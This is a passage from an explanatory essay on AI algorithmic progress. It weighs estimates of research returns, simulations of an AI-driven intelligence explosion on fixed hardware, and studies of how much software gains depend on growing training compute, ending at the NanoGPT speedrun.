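Epoch AI gives most weight to chess, where Stockfish's developers record the gain from each change. The estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could well be 1. But Epoch AI measures effort by the number of test runs, which require computers as well as ideas, so the estimate may be a poor guide to what more thinking would achieve on fixed hardware.

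Each of the other four estimates rests on one average growth rate. For linear programming and SAT solvers, Epoch AI took that rate from the comparisons by Koch and colleagues and by Fichte and colleagues. None of the four estimates is significantly above 1. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's median for the whole US economy is only 0.25, so research seems to yield unusually high returns in software. Forecasters have used these estimates. For example, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has a default of 1.25 for software.

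Eth and Davidson also make a rougher estimate of r. The median algorithm family studied by Sherry and Thompson improved by 28% a year on very large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson rightly advise taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt", since programming jobs are a poor measure of research on algorithms.

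The loop depends on how much compute AI systems need to run, but the image-recognition estimate measures how much they need for training. If researchers make a model half as large, running it takes half as much compute, but training it takes a quarter as much, because a smaller model also needs less data. On that reasoning, r for running efficiency could be as low as 0.7. Hernandez and Brown's data suggest a higher value, since the compute needed to run image-recognition models fell about as fast as the compute needed to train them. More efficient training also lets developers build a more capable model with the same chips.

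The assumed rate of past software progress matters as much as any of this. Suppose that research effort on language models doubled every year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated that training efficiency tripled every year, which is 1.6 doublings, so r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research effort, would be 1.6. Ho now thinks that tenfold a year is closer to the truth, which is 3.3 doublings and would make r 3.3. Ho writes that the correction should raise the estimates several-fold, but in this simple calculation it roughly doubles them.

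Ho is far from certain about the tenfold figure and gives an 80% range of 2 to 50 times a year. In the same example, that range puts r between 1 and 5.6. The threefold estimate could also be too high. The researcher Parker Whitfill has pointed out that it treats all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

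### A simulation with compute held constant

Davidson and Houlden use the model to estimate how fast and how far the loop would go. Their simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From then on, compute is constant, including compute for experiments, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. They assume that software, measured in research output, had been doubling every three months, and that software and growing compute had each produced half of recent AI progress.

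Although the company now has 900 times as much research labour, Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would initially be only 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers gave answers equivalent to about a tenfold speed-up, and a simple economic model gave a fifteenfold one. The model assumes that extra thinking can partly replace extra experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that an intelligence explosion crucially depends on this assumption.

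For r, they start from image recognition and make five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Software also improves after the main training, for example through fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware to work with | 1.7 |
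| Returns worsen in the years before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgement calls. The doubling in the second row, for instance, is a compromise between estimated factors of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden give the result a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Eth and Davidson had earlier put the chance of an explosion on fixed hardware at 30 to 60%.

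The simulation also needs a limit on software efficiency gains, because no program could produce expert-level thinking on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden start from the human brain, which they estimate performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. They assume that the first AI system able to take over the research needs 10^28 operations of training. Matching the brain's efficiency would then reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of 10,000, with an uncertainty range of 100 to a million.

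Davidson and Houlden think software could go well beyond the brain. A person sees little data relative to the size of the brain, spends much of life learning things unrelated to AI research, and cannot exchange thoughts directly with colleagues. They add up guesses for such handicaps and get another 4 to 14 factors of ten. They cut the upper figure to 10, partly because some gains may overlap. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first such AI system.

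This is probably the weakest part of the simulation. The researchers who built it acknowledge that the gains would be much larger than any on record. The largest recorded gain is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the training efficiency of models at GPT-2's level. The researchers also have to guess how r falls as software approaches its ceiling. In the simulation, r drops by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. In reality, it might stay high until software is close to its limits, or it might collapse early because further gains need enormous experiments.

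Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. They express the results in years of AI progress at the recent overall pace. Because hardware contributed to that pace, matching three years of it with software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. Three years of overall progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

| Progress from software alone | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
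|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They warn that at most the first digit of these numbers is meaningful. Fitting ten years' worth of progress into one year requires both that software's limit is far off and that returns stay high until software gets near it. They rule out 30 years' worth unless AI finds a radically different way to make progress.

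In a typical run, with all four parameters at their middle values, the model gives 26 doublings of software in the first year, or a little over three years of overall progress. The pace peaks about 17% above its starting level after eight doublings, then falls as r drops below 1. A steady eightfold speed-up without any feedback would give 32 doublings. So the three years of progress come from the sudden arrival of so many AI researchers rather than from feedback, and r mainly affects how long the speed-up lasts. The dramatic outcomes come from runs with a much higher r or a larger initial speed-up.

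Assuming a sudden arrival is a simplification, because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden therefore ran a version in which AI takes over the research gradually. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because that version starts earlier, with a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

New models also take months to train, which might slow the loop. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. Davidson and Houlden tested a similar rule in their simulation, and it hardly changed the results.

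### How much of past progress came from growing training compute

All these estimates of r are based on the assumption that past software gains came from research effort, or from a mix of research effort and experiments. Ho objects in Epoch AI's essay that much of the measured gain may have come from using methods whose benefit grows with scale, such as the transformer, in ever larger training runs. That part of the gain would stop on fixed hardware, no matter how many AI researchers there were. If it made up half of the doublings behind an estimate of 1.4, the true r would be 0.7, and the loop would fade instead of accelerating.

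Eth and Davidson had raised a related concern that each new scale of hardware may have offered its own easy improvements, which researchers on fixed hardware would run out of. Davidson and Houlden therefore cut r by 44%, from 3 to 1.7. They base the size of the cut on two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown, who kept to AlexNet's level of accuracy, found that it doubled every 16 months. The studies used different methods and covered different years, so the gap between them is weak evidence for the effect of a fixed hardware scale. Yet a cut of slightly more than half would have put Davidson and Houlden's final estimate of r below 1.

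Defenders of the argument can reply that AI researchers would look for different improvements. For decades, computing power grew much faster than the number of researchers, which favoured methods that use a lot of computation. With fixed chips and a rapidly growing AI workforce, Eth and Davidson expect methods that take a lot of thought to become more competitive. They mention better prompts, fine-tuning, and software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps. AI researchers might stop training models and design systems explicitly, as people tried to do in the early decades of AI.

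Ho accepts that AI researchers could in principle find many improvements that work at a fixed scale, or a few that make much better use of existing compute. But Ho suspects these are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. This reasoning is weak if, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, developers had little reason to look.

Software progress on fixed hardware may be easier if most past progress came from better data rather than from scaling up a few inventions, because AI researchers could continue it by writing better training examples and exercises. Ho notes that AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation. Still, nobody knows how far AI systems could take this by themselves, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists both data and compute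 as things that may slow the loop of AI improving AI. Ho now considers an intelligence explosion less likely than before, but still gives about a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold in a single year.

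## The view that software progress follows hardware progress

The opposite view is that software improves so fast largely because hardware does. If so, software progress would slow soon after hardware progress stopped, whether people or AI systems did the research.

### Hanson's puzzle

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that algorithms seemed to have improved at a similar rate to computer hardware, which had become about a million times cheaper in four decades. Hardly any other useful product had come close to that. The similarity puzzled him because the two come from very different kinds of work. Huge companies develop chips in large, closely coordinated research departments, while algorithms come mostly from small groups who copy each other and stick to their own kind of problem. Hanson thought the coincidence called for a common cause.

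By "similar" he meant that the growth rates were within a factor of two of each other, which still allows large differences in total gains. One of his examples is the simulation of many bodies that attract one another, such as the stars in a galaxy. Over 30 years, hardware made these simulations 10^7 times faster and software made them 10^10 times faster. The software gain was a thousand times larger, even though the yearly growth rates were 71% for hardware and 115% for software.

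Hanson considered four explanations. In the one he preferred, there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on the computers of the day. Faster computers let researchers try more of them, and some turn out to beat the best existing method. He later added that people may also know of better algorithms that don't work on small machines. He doubted the other three explanations. One was that chips and algorithms are both digital, so engineers can reason about them formally, but many other digital technologies have improved more slowly. Another was that designers in both fields use software tools, but people in neither field give them much of the credit. The last was that new algorithms make each generation of chips possible, but that was not what he had heard.

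If Hanson is right, governments should prioritize funding hardware research over algorithm research, since the algorithms will come anyway, only a bit later. He also concluded that self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains, which would make an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware less likely.

### Methods that pay off only on large machines

When a language model processes a word, it scores how relevant each earlier word is and converts the scores into weights with an exponential function. In larger models each score is a sum of more terms, so scores can grow so large that their exponentials exceed what the chip's number format can hold. QK normalisation prevents this by rescaling the numbers used to compute the scores. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge writes that the technique has little effect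 on pretraining loss in small models but is vital for training large ones stably. Researchers with only small computers would have had little reason to adopt it.

Older algorithms show the same pattern in a milder form. A program that finds the nearest petrol station on a map, for example, searches a set of points for the closest one. Sherry and Thompson calculate that better algorithms have made this kind of search about 15 times faster for 100 points and about 4 million times faster for 100 million points. A computer without enough memory for the larger set therefore benefits much less from the better algorithms.

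Hanson suspected that newer algorithms might also have more overhead, making them slower than older ones on small problems. In at least one famous case, Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 method for multiplying matrices, the overhead is so high that apparently nobody has ever implemented it. But this is unusual. For 65% of their algorithm families, Sherry and Thompson could count the steps of the earliest and latest algorithms with overhead included. On problems with a million items, including overhead barely changed the improvement they measured.

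In *The Bitter Lesson*, AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) makes the best-known argument that growth in computing power determines which AI methods succeed. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he saw researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and simpler methods that could use far more computation overtook these programs. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

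Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them will stay the same, but massively more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. His examples, drawn from four fields, are all successes for computation, and he doesn't measure how much each kind of method contributed. Still, they include some of the most important advances in AI, and it is hard to see how they could have happened on the computers of the 1970s.

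### Ideas that take computers to test

A developer who wants to remove junk from a model's training text usually tests a filter by training one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, and then comparing them. The developer has to run this test because they cannot work out which filter is best by reasoning alone.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments of this kind by pairing published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and training small models on the combinations. With 10^19 operations per model, six years of better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design over the same period made it 3.7 times more efficient. The gain from data supports the idea that software can progress on fixed hardware, since it appears without any increase in training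 compute. But many of the data improvements seem to have come from trial and error, which itself takes compute. A commenter in *revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that training runs have grown so fast that even comparatively modest experiments use a tremendous amount of compute.

Under this mechanism, software progress would continue after hardware stopped improving, but it might slow. A team that can test 1,000 ideas a year could still test that many, and more if it found ways to test them with less compute. But better hardware would no longer increase that number, and those increases may have made up for good ideas becoming rarer.

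### Cheaper computers bring in money and people

When mobile phones became powerful enough to run maps, games and video, they created a market for apps, and many programmers started writing them. Phone software then improved partly because so many more people were working on it.

AI laboratories have grown in a similar way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year, and calls it plausible that the same investment drives growth in both staff and compute. If investors lost interest because computers had stopped improving, software research would lose funding too.

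Slower hardware progress could also lead to more software progress. A company that expects a faster chip next year can wait for it, but once chips stop improving, it has to pay programmers to get more speed. Something like this happened to ordinary software. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) describes how the programmer Herb Sutter warned in his article "The Free Lunch Is Over" that many programs would no longer run much faster each year on new machines. To keep making them faster, programmers had to rewrite them to divide their work among several processor cores.

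### Research that removes obstacles to scale

Millidge argues that the main purpose of language model design is to remove whatever stops a model from getting better as it grows. People often imagine instead that researchers try small changes until the loss falls.

A good example is the depth of a neural network, which is the number of layers it has. Until about 2015, designers stacked layers so that each one transformed the output of the one before. If each layer shrinks the signal to 0.9 times its size, 73% of it is left after three layers but only 0.003% after 100. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 layers. The signals that adjust the network during training shrink or grow in the same way, so very deep networks hardly learned. The solution was the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its result. It made much deeper networks possible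 but was of little use in a network with three layers.

Attention similarly helped models handle longer texts. Earlier networks such as the LSTM squeezed all they had read into a memory of fixed size, and the training signal faded over long passages. With attention, a model can look back at each earlier word directly. A third invention, the mixture of experts, uses only a small part of the model for each word. According to Millidge, the largest models without it have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest with it have about 10 trillion.

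Patel and Han use Millidge's argument to explain why better model design produced such a small gain in their experiments: 3.7-fold over six years, or 24% a year. They trained small models, and they think research on model design has mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable. If training runs stopped growing, there would be no new obstacles to using more compute, and much of this research would lose its purpose.

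That is probably the best argument that AI software depends on hardware, but it has limits. Millidge thinks most obstacles begin as small inefficiencies and get worse with scale, so removing one often helps small models a little as well. Some obstacles also come from a part of the hardware that has fallen behind, and software has improved to get around them. Modern AI chips can do arithmetic much faster than their memory can supply the data. For every word it writes, a model has to reread stored information about all the earlier words, which uses up the memory's capacity. Grouped-query attention reduces how much is stored by letting several parts of the model share the same information. Millidge says this and related methods increased the length of text models could handle from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands, without a redesign of the hardware.

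### Other reasons the rates might match

Hardware and software could improve at similar rates without either driving the other. Spending on computing supports both chip factories and programmers, and universities train people for both fields. If money is the common cause, software could keep improving after a physical limit stopped chips from improving, as long as the funding continued.

The coincidence may also come from the choice of examples. Hanson took several of his from a draft of Grace's study, and Grace herself warned of this bias. A problem on which nobody makes progress is unlikely to become a famous example, and people tend to stop tracking a problem once a new algorithm makes it trivial. This would leave the examples where software and hardware both had a lot to contribute. The choice of measure matters too. Grace notes that when a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number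 of positions it examines grows exponentially while its rating rises only linearly.

Sherry and Thompson surveyed textbook algorithms and found no common rate of improvement. Many families had hardly improved, and some had improved much faster than hardware. This removes much of the coincidence that Hanson set out to explain, but it doesn't refute his explanation, because the examples of software progress relying on hardware don't depend on that coincidence.

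### What happened when processors slowed down

Between 1985 and 2002, the clock speed of a typical processor rose from 25 megahertz to 3 gigahertz. At that pace it would have reached about 270 gigahertz by 2018, but it was only about 4 gigahertz that year. Processor performance grew by about 52% a year until 2003, by 23% a year from then until 2011, and by only 4% a year after 2015. Instead of raising clock speeds, manufacturers put more cores on each chip. Graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, kept improving quickly.

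Hanson predicted from this that algorithms for parallel hardware would improve as fast as before, while serial algorithms, which do one step after another, would improve more slowly. He also expected progress in parallel hardware to slow eventually, when saving power would require designs that avoid erasing information (reversible computing), and he expected progress in algorithms to slow with it.

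Optimization solvers allow a rough test of this view. The table shows yearly rates of improvement from software alone, based on gains that Koch and colleagues reported from their own tests and earlier studies.

| | Before processors slowed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 64% a year (1987–2001) | 12% a year (2001–2020) |
| Mixed-integer programs, CPLEX only | 64% a year (1997–2002) | 17% a year (2002–2012) |

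This supports Hanson less strongly than it first appears to. For linear programs, most of the slowdown in software came before the slowdown in hardware. Between 1997 and 2001, CPLEX got only about 23% faster a year on them, while processors were still getting about 50% faster. For mixed-integer programs, the early period includes the 1998 release that used up 30 years of neglected research, so some slowdown was likely in any case. The later rate also underestimates progress, because the 2002 version ran out of time on a quarter of the problems.

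The split between serial and parallel methods doesn't fit well either. Solvers for mixed-integer programs kept improving mostly by avoiding branches, which leaves less work to divide among extra cores. On one problem, the old solvers went through 28,354 branches and the new ones needed one. Of the 339 problems in the study, the new solvers finished 25 without branching, while the old ones finished only two that way. Koch and colleagues write that progress in hardware and progress in algorithms reinforce each other less than they used to. Linear programming fits Hanson's prediction better, since *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* links its recent gains to graphics processors.

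His prediction was most successful for neural networks, which also run mostly on graphics processors. He made it in 2013, a year after AlexNet, and neural networks have improved enormously since then. Transformers make much better use of parallel chips than LSTMs did, because they can process all the words of a training text at once instead of one after another. But AI also attracted huge amounts of money and many researchers over those years, so the shared-funding explanation fits just as well.

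Discoveries made on paper don't seem to have followed hardware progress at all. They became rarer after the 1970s among the algorithm families Sherry and Thompson studied, even though processors improved by about 50% a year in the 1990s.

### Would software stop, or only slow down?

The strong form of the claim that software progress follows hardware progress is that software stops improving soon after hardware does. The weak form is that software keeps improving for a while as people use up existing ideas, and then improves more slowly.

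The evidence is much better for the weak form. Solvers were still improving with every release in 2020, when faster hardware was adding little. Even Sutton says that if computation were constant, human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Millidge, 2026) explains why this would work. A small model cannot learn everything about its data, so it helps to build in some of the structure by hand. The assumptions built in this way never match the world perfectly, but they limit the model only when there is enough compute and data to do without them. On fixed hardware, researchers could return to the methods Sutton advises against, though he would expect their gains to level off.

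A need for large computers also doesn't imply a need for ever larger ones, and large computers would still be available if hardware stopped improving. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, says in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that AI is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

The equations in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* give a formal version of the weak claim. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use the same research equation as Epoch AI, except that E is experiment compute instead of research effort. As before, A is software efficiency, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. While E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growth at λ/β times that rate, so halving the growth of experiment compute eventually halves the growth of software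 efficiency. If E stops growing altogether, the equation gives

A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where t is the number of years since the halt, g is the growth rate of A just before it, and A starts at 1. Suppose that software efficiency had been tripling every year, which makes g about 1.1.

| Years after the halt | If tripling had continued | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
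| 5 | 243 | 14 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 42 | 12 | 4.8 |

Software keeps improving in all of these columns, but the difference between slowing and stopping may not matter much to someone who expected it to keep tripling. With β = 1, the growth rate halves within 11 months.

The slowdown starts immediately because the model includes no stock of unused ideas, though in reality there would be one. For example, Millidge expects sparse attention, in which a language model uses only a selection of the earlier words, to make it practical to process texts 10 to 100 times longer, which would be useful on today's chips. Nobody knows how large the stock is, and it would exclude ideas that only work on machines bigger than today's.

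The model also leaves out human researchers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker add them in an appendix, giving them about two-thirds of the weight and experiment compute the rest. On their numbers, if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while its compute stayed fixed, software would still improve by about 35% a year in the long run. Ten years of that staff growth would require about 110 times as many researchers, so most of the labour would eventually have to come from AI systems.

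## Whether software gains remain when training compute is held fixed

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that software made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over the same years, developers trained much larger models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the gain from software might have been only about 20-fold if every training run had stayed at 10^16 FLOP, which a modern AI chip can perform in less than a minute. Researchers who measure progress at fixed compute in other ways get higher figures. The results differ mainly because some count gains from better data and because they fix compute at very different levels.

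### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, which measure what a component contributes by removing it. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | What it replaced | Gain in training efficiency |
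|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the network's parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, which marks the order of words by rotation | Encoding by sine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU, an older function | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | An older schedule | under 1.05 |

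None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they saved less compute than their separate gains implied. Multiplying the individual gains of four changes (all except AdamW) predicts that a model without them would need 3.55 times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues trained such a model, it needed only 1.33 times as much. They suggest that, similarly, a Model T engine might run even worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the parts around it wouldn't fit. The swap would therefore exaggerate how much engines have improved.

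Some improvements are hard to test in such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research: about twofold for mixture of experts, 1.7-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and up to threefold for better data. Including these and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, they could explain a gain of about 76-fold at this scale, whereas the estimate of 22,000-fold is about 290 times as large.

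### LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the results for each design. Ten times more compute removes about 14% of the removable loss for an LSTM and about 19% for a Transformer.

The difference compounds, although it looks small. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at the easier loss target and 29-fold at the harder one. If the curves continue in the same way, it would have been about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and in the hundreds by 2023.

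They found hardly any such divergence between Transformers with the older components and those with modern ones, or between models trained with SGD and those trained with AdamW. Most of the improvements they tested seem to help about equally at every scale. Progress of this kind would survive if training compute stopped growing, but there has been rather little of it.

### Dividing compute between model and data

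Another improvement that depends on scale is a rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's group had tested.

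Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the training compute of a notable model in 2023. For that much compute, their formulas give a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens of text under Kaplan's rule, and one with about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. By the same formulas, following the Chinchilla rule could match the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

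| Training compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The new rule requires no new chips or code, but it barely helps developers with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and helps those with 10^24 a great deal. These gains also depend on developers having followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. For many models, nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

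### The reconstructed total

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues multiply three factors. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule gives 352, the Chinchilla rule gives 3.7, and all the improvements that they treat as independent of scale give 2.6. The product is about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. That is still 6.5 times less than 22,000, and better data or a long list of small improvements may account for the rest. (Earlier versions of the paper have other totals. Epoch AI quotes one of more than 20,000, for a somewhat larger scale.)

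Because the factors multiply, they can be compared by the number of doublings each contributes. The Transformer accounts for 8.5 doublings, the Chinchilla rule for 1.9 and everything else for 1.4. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the doublings. At 10^16 FLOP, the total software gain shrinks to about 20-fold. Ten years of Moore's law bring a 32-fold gain, so software would have improved less than hardware at that scale.

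The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the measurements behind it. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older chips, and their largest LSTM used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times larger. They tested how the total changes if the difference between the two curves' exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger. It ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP is held fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million if the curves can also shift at that point. It is more certain that the two scale-dependent improvements account for most of the gain, since they do so in every case.

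The LSTM may also have had an unfair disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Several earlier studies found that different designs improve with scale at much the same rate, although one on speech recognition found the same difference between LSTMs and Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data or on post-training (the fine-tuning and practice that follow pretraining), which together account for much of AI's recent improvement.

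### Progress compared with what?

A hypothetical laboratory adopts Transformers with mixture of experts and invents nothing afterwards. Each year it trains the same design with about four times as much compute, matching the growth in compute of notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its software efficiency, measured against LSTMs, would rise by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's lead grows with each larger run. Measured against dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every word, its software would stay twice as efficient, so its yearly progress would be zero.

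Both calculations are correct, but only the one that gives zero measures how much software progress would remain if the laboratory's training compute stopped growing. An estimate that uses an old design as its baseline can show fast software progress even when nobody is finding anything new.

Even the constant factor of two for mixture of experts may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but if either is roughly right, even more of past progress depended on larger training runs.

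Software could still improve if training compute stopped growing. Suppose compute had stopped growing in 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the world had still been using LSTMs. Inventing the Transformer would then have made training several hundred times more efficient without any more chips. But inventions this large are rare. Gundlach and colleagues found two in 11 years, and one of those corrected a mistake from two years earlier.

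### The XLab study

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) looked for improvements that would still be available if computing power stopped growing. They distinguished compute-dependent advances, whose gains grow with scale, from compute-independent ones, which help about as much in small training runs as in large ones.

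They first used published results to sort well-known advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. In the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, the best earlier system for translating English into French had taken 23 times as much training compute as a Transformer that performed about as well. From this and a second comparison, they estimated the Transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times. They put mixture of experts at 7 to 11 and sparse attention at about 5 to 7, and classed all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances had smaller gains, such as 1.7 for rotary encoding and 1.67 for layer normalisation, a way of keeping signals in a steady range. Josephson (2025), one of the study's authors, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

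They then tested several of the advances in two small versions of GPT-2. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each took to reach the loss of an unimproved model.

| Advance | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus Flash Attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
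| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A figure below 1 means the advance made training less efficient. Sparse attention and multi-query attention (a method that saves memory) did harm in the smaller model and almost none in the larger one, which fits the idea that they need scale. But a training test doesn't measure the main benefit of multi-query attention, which is that a trained model can generate text up to 12 times faster.

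The supposedly compute-independent advances fit their label less well, because their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, they would provide no benefit in a large model. It probably doesn't, because leading models still use these methods or close relatives of them, but testing two such similar sizes isn't enough to be sure. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unimproved model (3.42 against 3.54), so its gain should have been above 1 by the study's definition.

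Sanderson and colleagues conclude that language models would keep improving if compute were frozen, but that the largest gains need scale. They also point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million chip-hours on better chips and performed about the same or worse. The comparison is rough, because the two companies also used different data, and some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

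Several of DeepSeek's most important methods, including mixture of experts, were compute-dependent. American export controls limited the chips DeepSeek could buy, but it had enough for these methods to work.

### Better data on a fixed budget

The experiments at MIT and Chicago left out better data, which is the main subject of the study by Patel and Han. At 10^19 FLOP, they found a 12-fold gain from six years of better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model design. Multiplied together, these make a 44-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year.

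But Patel and Han also compared the two ends of the period directly, measuring the 2025 design trained on 2025 data against the 2019 design trained on 2019 data. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, with a range of 1.49 to 1.65, or about 15-fold over six years. That is only a third of what multiplying the separate gains suggests. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined design changes. The shortfall here is a little puzzling, because Patel and Han also report that design and data contribute almost independently to a model's test scores. Still, the direct comparison is the better guide to what someone with a fixed budget would have gained.

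The data changed a great deal in those six years. The 2019 collection contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For the 2025 collection, researchers drew on a crawl of the whole web and trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han compared their models by scores on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests instead of by loss, because the models had learned from different texts. This choice affected the results. Training on the Pile, a collection from the years in between that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, led to much lower scores than training on the older web pages. The Pile might have led to better scores on a test of programming.

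It's not clear that the 12-fold gain would carry over to the largest models. Patel and Han think a small model benefits from carefully selected data because it has little capacity, while a large one can train on a lot of low-quality data without much harm. Forethought cites a paper that claims filtering helps less and less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. If so, small experiments overstate the gains from data at large scale, whereas they understate the gains from the Transformer.

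Filtering also has a limit, because most of the collections in the study were selected from the same web crawl. Patel and Han did not test text written by AI systems or paid experts, which developers now use to get around that limit.

Gundlach is more sceptical about data in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which examines how the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a test of common sense using less than 30 billion tokens of carefully chosen text. OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion, mostly by going through a much smaller collection around ten times. Some of the reduction in data therefore came from not repeating text and from choosing a better amount of it. Gundlach suspects that higher quality alone, with the amount of data unchanged, gave a two- to fourfold gain. When compute is fixed, the distinction matters only for future gains, because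 developers can stop repeating their data only once.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, isolates software progress unusually well. Participants compete to train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Training ends when the model's loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. The hardware, data and target stay the same, so shorter times have to come from better software.

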